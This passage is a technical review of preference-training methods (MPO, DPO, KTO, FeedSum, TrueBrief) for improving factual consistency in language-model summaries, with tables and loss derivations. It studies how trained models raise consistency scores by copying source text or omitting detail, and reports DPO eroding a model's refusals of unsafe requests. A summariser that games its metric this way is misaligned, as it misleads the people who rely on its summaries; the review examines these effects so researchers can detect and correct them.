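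| LLaMA-3.2 (3B), TL;DR | 91.4 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 83.7 |

Sampling is much the worst strategy for the older models, BART and GPT-J. For LLaMA-3.2 on Reddit posts it costs less than eight points.

### Always preferring the beam-search summary

Choi and colleagues used this difference directly to label preference pairs. In their method, model-based preference optimisation (MPO), an SFT model summarises each source twice, once with beam search and once by sampling. MPO always labels the beam-search summary as preferred, then trains the model on the pairs with DPO. They wanted to avoid metrics as well as human labels, because a model trained on a metric may learn to exploit the metric's errors.

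MPO needs little data or compute. On TL;DR it used about 6,450 pairs, one per post, and training took around an hour and a half on one GPU. For GPT-J, the rejected summaries came from sampling at a temperature of 5. Their average AlignScore was 24.7, compared with 89.2 for the preferred ones. With a gap that large, few of the labels can have been wrong.

With beam search, GPT-J's AlignScore on TL;DR rose from 89.2 to 91.6 after MPO training, and its FactCC score rose from 64.2 to 72.1. These averages may cover different posts, because the SFT model had a "response ratio" of only 81.2%, presumably the share of posts for which it wrote anything, while the MPO model's was 99.9%. Greedy decoding gives a cleaner comparison, because both models responded to over 99% of posts. AlignScore rose slightly more in that setting, from 83.5 to 86.8.

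Switching the SFT model from greedy decoding to beam search, without MPO, raised its score from 83.5 to 89.2, a larger gain than MPO produced. However, GPT-J took about 20 hours to summarise the test set with beam search, compared with five and a half with greedy decoding. MPO achieved more than half of beam search's gain at the speed of greedy decoding.

Results for other models were mixed. Mistral 7B gained 4.3 points on TL;DR and 2.3 on XSum. Llama 2 7B gained 0.4 on TL;DR and 1.5 on XSum. More supervised training on reference summaries helped it more on TL;DR, raising its score by 3.0.

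MPO works better when a better decoding strategy produces the preferred summaries. With BART on XSum, MPO raised the AlignScore from 61.9 to 66.4, and to 68.9 when the preferred summaries came from Lookahead, a decoding strategy designed for faithfulness. This fits the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the quality of the preferred texts limits what DPO can achieve. But Lookahead scored 67.8 without any preference training, so decoding alone can produce most of the gain from 61.9 to 68.9.

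MPO did less well when people and language models judged its summaries than when AlignScore scored them. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, MPO's summaries beat those of the SFT model in 51% of comparisons with greedy decoding and 59% with beam search. Against GPT-J trained with DPO on OpenAI's human comparisons, they won 50% and 47%, respectively. Ten students compared summaries of 100 posts and chose MPO over DPO 51 times.

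That 51% is not a reliable estimate of how often people would prefer MPO in general, because Choi and colleagues did not pick the posts at random. In half of them only MPO's summary had an AlignScore above 50, and in the other half only DPO's did. The students chose MPO in 35 of the first 50 cases and in 16 of the other 50, so they agreed with AlignScore 69 times out of 100. The experiment is a reasonable test of AlignScore on clear-cut cases, but not of which model is more accurate.

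The students also marked summaries that were inconsistent with the post. They marked only DPO's summary in 36 cases, only MPO's in 29, both in 25 and neither in 10. The gap of seven cases could easily be chance, although Choi and colleagues describe DPO as significantly worse. MPO's 54 inconsistent summaries out of 100 are more striking, although the selection makes the sample harder than average.

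### Consistency gained by copying

Choi and colleagues also repeated the training for three rounds. In each round, the latest model generated the preferred summaries with beam search, and the original SFT model generated the rejected ones. The temperature for the rejected summaries fell from 5 to 3 to 1 over the rounds. Faithfulness improved with each round, but the summaries copied more and more from the source.

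One Reddit post was by someone who wanted to become an anaesthetist. The SFT model's summary added that the writer was unsure about "going about it the right way", which the post does not say. After one round of MPO, the summary no longer included this claim. After three rounds, it began by copying the post's title, "Any doctors or med students lurking?", which is faithful to the source but useless in a summary.

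The likely cause is that the SFT model's beam-search summaries already contained some copied phrases, and each round labelled such summaries as preferred again. A random sample at a temperature of 5 shares almost no phrases with the post, so the model can also easily use copied phrases to tell beam-search summaries from random samples.

Consistency metrics do not penalise copying, because a source always supports its own sentences. A model can therefore raise its AlignScore by copying more, without getting better at condensing a text in its own words. Reporting the share of copied text along with the consistency score shows when this happens. Choi and colleagues did so with *extractive fragment coverage*, the proportion of a summary's words that belong to passages taken from the source. Some copying is harmless, and in a summary of a medical record it may be the safest way to state a dose.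 But a copied sentence can mislead if the record later corrects it.

### Near-identical summaries and two weak metrics

Beam search is more accurate on average than other decoding strategies, but not for every source. Ye and colleagues therefore still paired a model's own summaries, but checked each pair instead of applying the fixed rule. Their method has four steps.

1. The model writes two similar summaries of a source. These are either the two most likely results of one beam search, or the best beam-search result and the greedy one.
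2. SBERTScore and SummaC each score both summaries against the source.
3. Each metric votes for the summary that it scores higher. Using votes avoids having to put two different scales on a common footing.
4. If the votes agree, the pair goes into the DPO training set with the winner as the preferred summary. If not, a filter removes it.

The two best beam-search summaries had a similarity of 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. As with summaries A and B of the hospital note, this similarity makes the difference within a pair more likely to be factual.

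Between 27% and 37% of pairs triggered the filter, depending on the model and dataset. If each metric picked the more accurate summary 80% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 32% of pairs and be right 94% of the time when they agreed. Their true accuracy when they agree is probably lower, because both metrics compare the summary with individual source sentences and may miss the same errors.

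The next table shows AlignScores before and after training. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's summary to the earlier one, for 500 sources from each dataset. "DeepSeek" is a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | XSum: before | XSum: after | XSum: preferred (%) | TL;DR: before | TL;DR: after | TL;DR: preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
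| BART (0.4B) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 47.2 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 46.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0 | 91.4 | 93.5 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 40.8 |

BART gained by far the most, rising from 61.9 to 86.6 on XSum, which put the 2019 model level with LLaMA-3.2 as it was before training on the pairs. BART had learned to write XSum summaries from references full of unsupported details, so it started with many errors that training could remove. The newer models gained between 0.7 and 2.6 points. Each score after training is the better of two runs, one for each kind of pair, which overstates the gains, particularly the smaller ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek gained least because the labels reflect only its final summary and not mistakes in the reasoning before it.

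The LLM judge preferred the earlier summaries in seven of the eight comparisons. Its explanations mostly mentioned detail: the trained models left out details that might have been wrong, and the judge counted this against them. It also preferred summaries from models trained on human preferences to those from Ye and colleagues' models about 60% of the time. The trained models therefore probably gained some of their consistency by covering less, as happened with the entailment reward of Roit and colleagues. The judge was asked about important points and told to consider faithfulness if both summaries were poor, so its preferences are not evidence that the new summaries were less accurate.

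The filter helped less consistently than the metrics did. Ye and colleagues trained each model on each kind of pair with and without the filter, and it raised the AlignScore in 11 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five. It raised BART's score on XSum by six to eight points. On TL;DR, it lowered the scores of BART and GPT-J by up to 1.9 points with both kinds of pair. It also slightly lowered GPT-J's score on XSum when the pairs came from a single beam search.

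One possible reason is that the filter also discards correctly labelled pairs. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found this trade-off when they trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR. Removing pairs with uncertain labels helped even when it removed more than half of the data, as long as the wrong labels were concentrated among pairs that were hard to judge. Stricter filtering left too few pairs and made the results worse.

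### Why similar pairs failed in one experiment

Choi and colleagues had also tried similar pairs, training GPT-J to prefer its beam-search summaries to its greedy ones rather than to random samples. The model's AlignScore on TL;DR fell from 89.2 to 52.0, and its ROUGE-L score fell from 26.7 to 0.87 out of 100, meaning that its output had almost nothing in common with the reference summaries. Such output can still get an AlignScore of 52, so it is risky to rely on AlignScore alone. The researchers concluded that training had failed because the two summaries in each pair were too similar.

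Ye and colleagues suspected that the problem was the labels instead. They trained BART on XSum with three kinds of pair, each labelled in two ways. The starting score was 61.9.

| Pair | Similarity | AlignScore, best beam summary always preferred | AlignScore, metrics choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two best beam summaries | 0.94 | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| Best beam summary and greedy | 0.83 | 36.3 | 86.1 |
| Best beam summary and sampled | 0.35 | 66.4 | 72.0 |

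The figure of 66.4 comes from Choi and colleagues' own experiment. With labels from the metrics, similar pairs worked much better than dissimilar ones, so similarity itself was not the problem. Beam-and-greedy pairs led to 36.3 with one set of labels and 86.1 with the other.

The obvious explanation is *label noise*, meaning that the fixed rule often labelled the worse summary as preferred. The rule is nearly always right when a beam-search summary is paired with a random sample, but it can hardly do better than chance when the summary is paired with the second-best result of the same search, whose average AlignScore is only 0.4 points lower.

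But random errors in the labels should not destroy a summariser. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive what DPO aims for in this case. If a proportion $q$ of the labels for a pair favour the first summary, the loss is lowest when the margin between the two is

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Random labelling errors shrink the target margin without reversing it. With 20% of the labels wrong, $q$ is 0.8 for a summary that should always win, and the target margin is 1.39. The target falls to 0.20 with 45% wrong and to 0 with 50% wrong, and the model already satisfies a target of 0 before training.

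The experiments on noise fit this fairly well. Gao and colleagues deliberately corrupted their labels, and even with 45% of them wrong, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons with the SFT model. It did worse than the SFT model only when the labels were completely random. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on OpenAI's comparisons with 20% to 40% of the labels flipped. They gave suspicious pairs less weight, and GPT-5.1 preferred the results to those of ordinary DPO in about 61% of comparisons at each level of noise. So noise is worth correcting, but neither experiment tested factual accuracy separately from overall quality.

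BART's results are hard to explain by label noise alone. The pairs from a single beam search must have had the noisiest labels under the fixed rule, and training on them barely changed the model's score, as the formula predicts. The beam-and-greedy pairs had a larger gap in average accuracy, so their labels should have been better, but training on them ruined the model.

Choi and colleagues report an even stronger counterexample. When they reversed MPO's labels, so that GPT-J was trained to prefer gibberish to its beam-search summaries, its AlignScore fell only from 89.2 to 87.6, even though nearly all the labels were wrong. The drop was probably small because the gibberish was initially so unlikely that training could satisfy the loss by making it many times more likely without the model ever generating it. A greedy summary is already among the model's most likely outputs, so changing its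 probability directly affects what the model writes.

### Likelihood displacement

The other possible cause is the DPO loss, which depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the two summaries. In the earlier worked example, the log-ratios were +2 for the preferred summary and −3 for the rejected one. The loss would be the same if they were −2 and −7, because the gap would still be 5.

| | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −2 and −7 |
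|---|---|---|
| Gap | 5 | 5 |
| DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Preferred summary, relative to the reference model | 7.4 times as likely | 0.14 times as likely |
| Rejected summary, relative to the reference model | 0.05 times as likely | 0.001 times as likely |

The loss is the same, but in the second case the good summary has become about seven times less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, other texts must have become more likely, and the pair doesn't determine which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability moves to equally good texts and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

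Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why similar texts are at risk. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the preferred or the rejected text more likely. After one small training step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

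$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. If the texts are very different, $g_w \cdot g_l$ is small, so the preferred text becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. If they are similar, the two directions nearly coincide, and pushing the rejected text down drags the preferred one down too. For example, with $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 5$, the preferred text loses $C$ and the rejected one loses $4C$. The gap still grows by $3C$, as the loss requires.

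Yuan and colleagues also worked out which parts of a text lose probability. Suppose two summaries both end with "and went home the next day" and differ only in the diagnosis, which is "acid reflux" in one and "a heart attack" in the other. Under the simplifying assumptions of their proof, the probability of the words before the diagnosis does not change, and the correct diagnosis becomes more likely. But each word of the shared ending becomes less likely, because it also occurs in the rejected text, so a longer ending loses more probability.

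They confirmed this by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to label statements as positive or negative. The full correct answer became more likely when it was only the label, and less likely when the correct and incorrect answers continued with the same words after the label. The problem also arises with real summaries. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries tended to fall.

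Displacement can reverse what a model was supposed to learn. In Razin and colleagues' simplest tests, training a model to answer "No" rather than "Never" sometimes made "Yes" much more likely. In a larger test, they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, apparently because most of the pairs contained two refusals and training made both less likely. In a hospital summary, the same effect could shift probability from the right diagnosis to a third one that appears in neither summary in the pair.

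Shared wording is a poor guide to which pairs cause displacement. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal and colleagues had observed in 2024 that preferred texts lose probability when the edit distance between the two texts, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, is small. Razin and colleagues tested this on general chat data, and edit distance did not predict the effect. A measure based on the model's internal representations did. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the vectors with which the model represents each position in the two texts, their score is

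$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

It has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, and its ranking of sets of pairs exactly matched the severity of displacement. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected text was often longer than the preferred one. Pairs of beam-search and greedy summaries may well fit this pattern, because every extra token lowers a text's total probability, so beam search tends to favour short texts.

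One remedy, from Pal and colleagues, is to add a penalty to the loss whenever the preferred text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, which would rule out the case of −2 and −7. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected text's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a gap of 3.5 and those of −2 and −7 give only 1.5, so the loss now favours the first case. Razin and colleagues had most success when they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, which prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. The problem is not settled, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) tries to suppress the rejected text without making the preferred text less likely too.

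### Systematic labels and similar pairs

Displacement alone cannot explain the collapse either. Ye and colleagues used pairs that were just as similar and the same kind of training, yet their models improved. They also trained GPT-J on TL;DR with the same two kinds of similar pair, always preferring the best beam-search summary. The better of the two runs reached 92.3, so combining this rule with similar pairs does not always cause a collapse.

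The most plausible explanation is that both causes contribute. A fixed rule makes systematic errors, whereas the errors in the noise experiments were random. If the beam-search summary always wins, every pair pushes the model in the same direction, and the model can learn anything that distinguishes beam-search from greedy summaries, such as being shorter. When the two summaries in a pair are similar, displacement can then move the model away from both kinds. When metrics choose the winner, the greedy summary sometimes wins, so pressures unrelated to accuracy largely cancel out.

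Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, support the first half of this account, though with chat answers rather than summaries. They paired answers by a stronger model, Gemma 2 9B, with answers by a weaker one, Mistral 7B. When a reward model labelled each pair, DPO raised the win rate of LLaMA-3.2 1B on a standard chat test from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's answer was always labelled as the better one, the rate fell to 10.3%. The two sets of labels disagreed on only about 30% of the pairs, and that much random noise did fairly little harm in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The model trained to always prefer Gemma's answers had picked up features of Gemma's style, such as frequent emojis. With Llama 2 7B, however, always preferring Gemma's answer gave a win rate only about one point lower than the reward model's labels did.

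Huang and Goyal also support using similar pairs when the labels are reliable. They score each pair by dividing the difference in quality, as measured by a reward model, by how much the texts differ. Training sets with a higher average score tended to produce better models, with a correlation of 0.59. The highest-scoring pairs differ little in wording but a lot in quality, which is what Ye and colleagues were trying to produce.

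To test the displacement half directly, researchers would have to track the log-probability of the preferred summaries while a model collapses. Ye and colleagues instead plotted how accurately BART told preferred from rejected summaries. Under the fixed rule, this accuracy stayed level throughout training on similar pairs, which suggests that BART learned little of use from the labels. But accuracy depends only on which summary has the higher log-ratio, so it can't show whether both summaries were becoming less likely.

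## Detailed ratings from a larger language model

Ye and colleagues' models became more consistent partly by leaving information out, since the labels did not reward coverage. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, had a larger language model rate summaries for coverage and brevity as well as accuracy. DPO on the resulting pairs improved Llama 3 8B on all three qualities, and human checkers confirmed the gains. Training worked much better when the larger model checked individual sentences and facts than when it scored whole summaries.

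### The FeedSum dataset

Song and colleagues' dataset, FeedSum, starts with 2,000 documents from each of seven collections. Four contain written texts (news, how-to guides, government reports and medical papers) and three contain conversations (everyday dialogues, interviews and meetings). Thirteen models summarised every document: three older summarisers such as BART, seven open language models, and three proprietary ones, including GPT-4 Turbo. About 125,000 of the 182,000 summaries remained after the researchers removed over-long documents and unusable ratings. Llama 3 8B, the model they later trained, wrote none of the summaries, so no pair was on-policy.

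The researchers compared four kinds of rating. The table shows how well each correlated with human scores on a separate dataset and what share of the rejected summaries came from the three older models.

| Grader | Rating | Correlation with people | Rejected summaries by older models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | One mark from 1 to 5 | 0.36 | 61 |
| Llama 3 70B | One mark from 1 to 5 | 0.47 | 74 |
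| Llama 3 70B | Three marks from 1 to 5 | 0.59 | 81 |
| Llama 3 70B | Three percentages from detailed checks | 0.65 | 31 |

The 70B grader rarely gave a language model's summary a mark below 4, so in most pairs based on its marks, the rejected summary came from an older model. Llama 3 8B could satisfy many of these pairs just by writing like a modern language model, which it already did. The detailed checks found good and bad summaries from every kind of model, so the pairs based on them contained more information about quality.

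### From sentences and key facts to preference pairs

The detailed checks use FineSurE, an evaluation method that gives the grader two tasks. It first compares each sentence of the summary with the document and either passes the sentence or names the type of error. It then looks in the summary for a list of *key facts*, short statements that a language model has extracted from the human-written reference summary. Three fractions follow:

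$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{sentences without errors}}{\text{all sentences}}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts included}}{\text{all key facts}},$$

$$\text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences containing a key fact}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

The average of the three is the summary's composite score. A summary with a composite of at least 80% can be the preferred text in a pair, and any summary of the same document that scores at least 20 points lower can be the rejected one.

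One pair summarises a radio report on a visit to Washington by Pakistan's president. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sentences, each of which passed the fact check and contained a key fact. Together they covered three of the five key facts, so the summary scored 100%, 60% and 100%, an average of 87%. Mistral 7B also covered three key facts, but it invented an attack on the US Embassy in Islamabad, and only one of its four sentences passed the fact check. Its summary scored 25%, 60% and 50%, an average of 45%.

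The same example shows a weakness in the completeness score. One of the five key facts is that officials described the visit as private, but this is not in the transcript. No faithful summary could include it, and a summary that made it up would gain 20 points for completeness. Unsupported details in reference summaries can therefore affect training, even though the model never learns to reproduce the references.

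Another problem is that averaging can favour a summary with a false sentence over a fully faithful one. Suppose the first scores 75% for faithfulness, 90% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, and the second scores 100%, 40% and 50%. The composites are 88% and 63%, so the first is preferred.

### Results with each kind of rating

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 92,000 pairs from each kind of rating. Llama 3 70B, which had also labelled most of the pairs, graded summaries of 1,400 test documents. Crowdworkers then checked the summaries of 70 documents, with three people on each task. All figures are percentages.

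| Summariser | Faithful: Llama 3 70B | Faithful: people | Complete: people | Concise: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 86.4 | 90.2 | 63.6 | 78.4 |
| DPO, one mark from 8B grader | 83.6 | 86.8 | 66.9 | 82.6 |
| DPO, one mark from 70B grader | 87.8 | 94.7 | 67.5 | 84.0 |
| DPO, three marks | 88.9 | 92.5 | 66.4 | 86.9 |
| DPO, detailed checks | 93.1 | 98.0 | 69.7 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 93.1 | 95.3 | 65.9 | 79.2 |

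With detailed ratings, the share of sentences that people judged faithful rose by almost eight percentage points. Completeness rose too, so the model did not become more accurate just by saying less. Ratings from the 8B grader, which was the same model as the one being trained, made the summaries less faithful. They also agreed least with people's ratings.

Song and colleagues released the best model as SummLlama3-8B and emphasise that it outperforms Llama 3 70B. Its lead comes mainly from conciseness, and on accuracy alone the two are about level. The 70B grader scored them equally, and people slightly preferred the small model, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. GPT-4o, grading the full test set, scored the larger model higher, at 92.5% to 90.1%. It also measured a smaller gain in faithfulness from training, 3.7 points instead of 6.7.

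Some of that lead may depend on how the model divides text into sentences. In one published example, the untrained model summarised a conversation about Thanksgiving dinner in six sentences, while SummLlama used one 46-word sentence. A one-sentence summary scores 100% for conciseness if it contains any key fact. The human checkers used the same formula, so their results don't rule out this effect.

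The checkers weren't specialists either. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2024) reports that automatic graders missed differences that experts found between language models and the summarisers trained on their output.

Supervised training made less use of the same ratings. Training Llama 3 8B to reproduce the highest-rated summary of each document raised its faithfulness to 89.4% but lowered its completeness from 58.3% to 55.1%. Training on the human references lowered faithfulness to 77.4%. Supervised training also led to more copying, whereas the share of new phrasing in DPO's summaries barely changed, from 69.6% to 69.1%. DPO's gain in faithfulness therefore did not come from copying, unlike some of the gains in Choi and colleagues' repeated rounds.

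### Training for accuracy alone

Song and colleagues also made preference pairs from each score separately, to find out whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and the other two qualities. Llama 3 70B graded the results.

| Pairs labelled by | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Faithfulness | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
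| Completeness | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| Conciseness | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 |
| Average of all three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

Labelling for all three qualities lowered faithfulness by about one point and raised completeness by nearly four, compared with labelling for faithfulness alone. For most uses, that is a good trade-off. The main conflict is between completeness and the other two qualities, since a summary that covers more has more opportunities for error. Training for completeness alone made the model less faithful than it was at the start.

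### DPO, PPO and KTO

The researchers also used the detailed ratings with PPO and with *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses. KTO does not need pairs. Each text only needs a label of good or bad, which is often easier to collect. With the same log-ratio $h_\theta$ as in DPO and equal weights for the two labels, the loss for one text is

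$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x,y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,}\\[4pt] 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h_\theta(x,y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. In DPO, the rejected summary serves as the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a good summary's log-ratio rises to +2 while $z_0$ stays at 0, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If $z_0$ also rises to 2, the loss stays at 0.50, so moving away from the reference model indiscriminately does not reduce the loss.

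KTO's loss levels off at both ends, so a text labelled good has almost no effect on training once it has become extremely unlikely. DPO, by contrast, gives a badly misordered pair nearly full weight. KTO's levelling off protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also stop the model from learning difficult distinctions.

| Method | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
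| No preference training | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| DPO | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |
| PPO | 84.2 | 55.8 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 80.9 | 59.3 | 78.8 |

KTO averaged 73.0%, almost the same as DPO's 73.5%, but its summaries were 12 points less faithful. Song and colleagues suggest that labelling texts separately leads a model to concentrate on its weakest quality, which here was conciseness. The settings may also be responsible, because Song and colleagues trained KTO with the same settings as DPO. The learning rate was ten times the starting point recommended by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who warn that too high a rate can make both good and bad texts less probable.

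PPO lowered all three scores. Its reward model, built from Llama 3 8B, produced scores that had a correlation of only 0.78 with the 70B model's ratings. The result is therefore better evidence about the reward model than about PPO, which nearly matched DPO in Rafailov and colleagues' test.

### How much data, and from where

The average of the three scores rose from 63.2% without preference training to 70.7% with 13,000 pairs, 73.0% with 46,000 and 73.5% with 92,000. Song and colleagues conclude that about 50,000 pairs are enough. Faithfulness levelled off earlier, reaching 93.7% with 23,000 pairs, and most of the later gain was in conciseness. Runs with larger datasets also used more training steps, so some of the gain may have come from the extra steps rather than the extra data.

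The researchers then replaced FeedSum with two existing datasets. UniSumEval contains human ratings of the same three qualities. SynFacEdit contains clinical summaries that a language model edited to create differences in accuracy.

| Training pairs | Number | Faithfulness (%) | Completeness (%) | Conciseness (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 63.2 |
| UniSumEval, human ratings | 1,000 | 87.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 66.6 |
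| SynFacEdit, clinical edits | 5,000 | 78.9 | 52.0 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| FeedSum, sample | 5,000 | 91.3 | 60.6 | 58.7 | 70.2 |

Even the FeedSum sample was five times as large as the set of human ratings, so FeedSum's advantage does not show that a language model's judgement is better. The main argument for automatic ratings is that they cost less. Detailed human ratings of 2,025 summaries cost over $30,000, or about $15 each. Oh (2025) found a similar advantage for quantity in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, where training on a large set of automatic labels produced better fact-checking models than training on a smaller set of human ones.

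The effect of the clinical pairs is harder to explain, because they targeted only accuracy but lowered faithfulness by 7.5 points. Song and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small size and its clinical focus. Size can't be the main reason, since 5,000 FeedSum pairs raised faithfulness by almost five points. Targeting a single quality can't be the main reason either, since FeedSum pairs labelled only for faithfulness raised it by almost eight points.

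The remaining explanations are the subject matter and the synthetic edits, and the experiment changed both at once. Hospital text has its own vocabulary and format, so a model trained on it may learn patterns that don't suit news or meetings. An edited summary is also likely to share most of its wording with the original, which can make likelihood displacement worse. The result shows that pairs made for accuracy in one domain can reduce accuracy in others. The test documents included medical papers but no hospital notes, so the experiment did not measure how the clinical pairs affect clinical summaries.

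### Later tests and other ways to combine qualities

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) tested SummLlama again, alongside Llama 3.1 8B without further training. SummLlama scored higher for faithfulness on two automatic grading methods, 85% to 82% on one and 94% to 89% on the other. The comparison is approximate because SummLlama was trained from the earlier Llama 3.

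Liu and colleagues criticise SummLlama for being too concise even when prompted to prioritise completeness. With such a prompt, it covered 63% of key facts, compared with 73% for Llama 3.1. However, these averages exclude summaries that scored perfectly on both completeness and conciseness, which made up 24% of SummLlama's summaries and 8% of Llama 3.1's. Including them would narrow the gap to about three points or less.

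SummLlama's advantage also shrank outside its training domains. On consumers' health questions, when prompted for balance, it scored 75% for completeness and 83% for conciseness, against 74% and 80% for Llama 3.1. Its lead in conciseness had been 28 points on FeedSum's own test documents.

Liu and colleagues trained three models on FeedSum summaries, using a ranking loss that rewarded completeness and conciseness but not faithfulness. Under FineSurE, faithfulness stayed the same for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 but fell from 90% to 81% for Mistral 7B. Mistral showed no drop under the other grading method, so that decline is uncertain, but no model gained more than two points under either method. Improving other qualities does not seem to make summaries much more accurate.

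An objective can combine accuracy with other qualities without taking a plain average of their scores. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward based on *hypervolume*, which for a single summary is the product of the amounts by which its scores exceed some minimum. With a minimum of 0, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7 and give a hypervolume of 0.24, while three scores of 0.7 have the same average but give 0.34. This penalises a summary that is very poor in one respect, but good coverage can still make up for a few errors.

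In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a model to revise existing summaries and used a stricter rule, keeping a revision as a training example only if every sentence was faithful, the other two scores were at least 50%, and all three scores had improved. Preference pairs could follow the same rule, with only error-free summaries eligible as the preferred text. The 75%-faithful summary in the earlier example would no longer qualify, however much it covered.

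## Errors planted in reference summaries

Most of the methods so far rely on a person, a metric or a language model to find the errors in a summary, and all of these miss some. When a program inserts errors into a good summary, the altered copy is known to be worse, so it can serve as the rejected text without further checking. TrueBrief, a framework that researchers at JPMorgan published in January 2026, trains small models on such pairs of original and altered summaries. DPO made the two smallest models slightly more accurate than SFT did, but the advantage disappeared at 3 billion parameters. Other experiments suggest that size matters less than how many errors a model makes to begin with and whether the rejected summaries contain similar errors.

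### How TrueBrief makes a rejected summary

The process starts with a human-written reference summary of a news article. Here is an invented one:

> Fire destroyed a warehouse in Leeds on Tuesday night. All 40 workers escaped unhurt.

First, a program picks out the named entities, such as places, dates and numbers. A language model then supplies "a close but different value" for each of them:

> Fire destroyed a warehouse in Bradford on Thursday night. All 50 workers escaped unhurt.

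Next, Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases at least one sentence. Its prompt tells it to preserve the meaning but invites it to add relevant details. The prompt contains only the sentence and not the article, so any detail it adds is a guess:

> Fire destroyed a warehouse in Bradford on Thursday night. All 50 workers got out safely after a smoke alarm alerted the night shift.

The rejected summary now has three intrinsic hallucinations from the swaps and one extrinsic hallucination, the smoke alarm. The original reference is the preferred summary. If the reference contains an unsupported statement, the altered copy will often contain it too, so the pair doesn't train the model to avoid it.

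Planting errors in reference summaries predates DPO. *CLIFF* (2021) made faulty summaries by swapping entities and by masking words for a model to fill in. One example changed the place where an owl was found from Flintshire to Bettisfield. CLIFF took its replacement entities from the source, so a model could not reject them just because they were missing from the article. Over 55% of the intrinsic errors that its annotators found in real summaries involved named entities, so swaps resemble a common kind of mistake but leave out many others. Researchers have since used GPT-4 to add errors to clinical summaries.

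### How obvious the errors should be

The JPMorgan researchers compared kinds of planted error by training the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o scored faithfulness by verifying individual claims. The model scored 0.77 after training on entity swaps and light additions. When the rejected summaries included heavy additions, it scored 0.74, the same as before this training.

The researchers attribute the three-point difference to crude errors, which they say teach the model about style instead of accuracy. One of TrueBrief's prompts, which may have produced the heavy additions, asks for five to ten extra sentences. A model can recognise such a text by its length or wordiness without consulting the article. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected texts have the dominant influence on the DPO loss, which would make this shortcut more of a concern. But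 the difference is small, and the TrueBrief researchers did not separately measure what the model had learned about style.

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, provide better evidence because they could adjust the errors gradually. They fine-tuned a model on half of the training data and had it write a faulty text for each source in the other half. At each token, with probability $\alpha$, the next word came from the original model before fine-tuning, which couldn't see the source:

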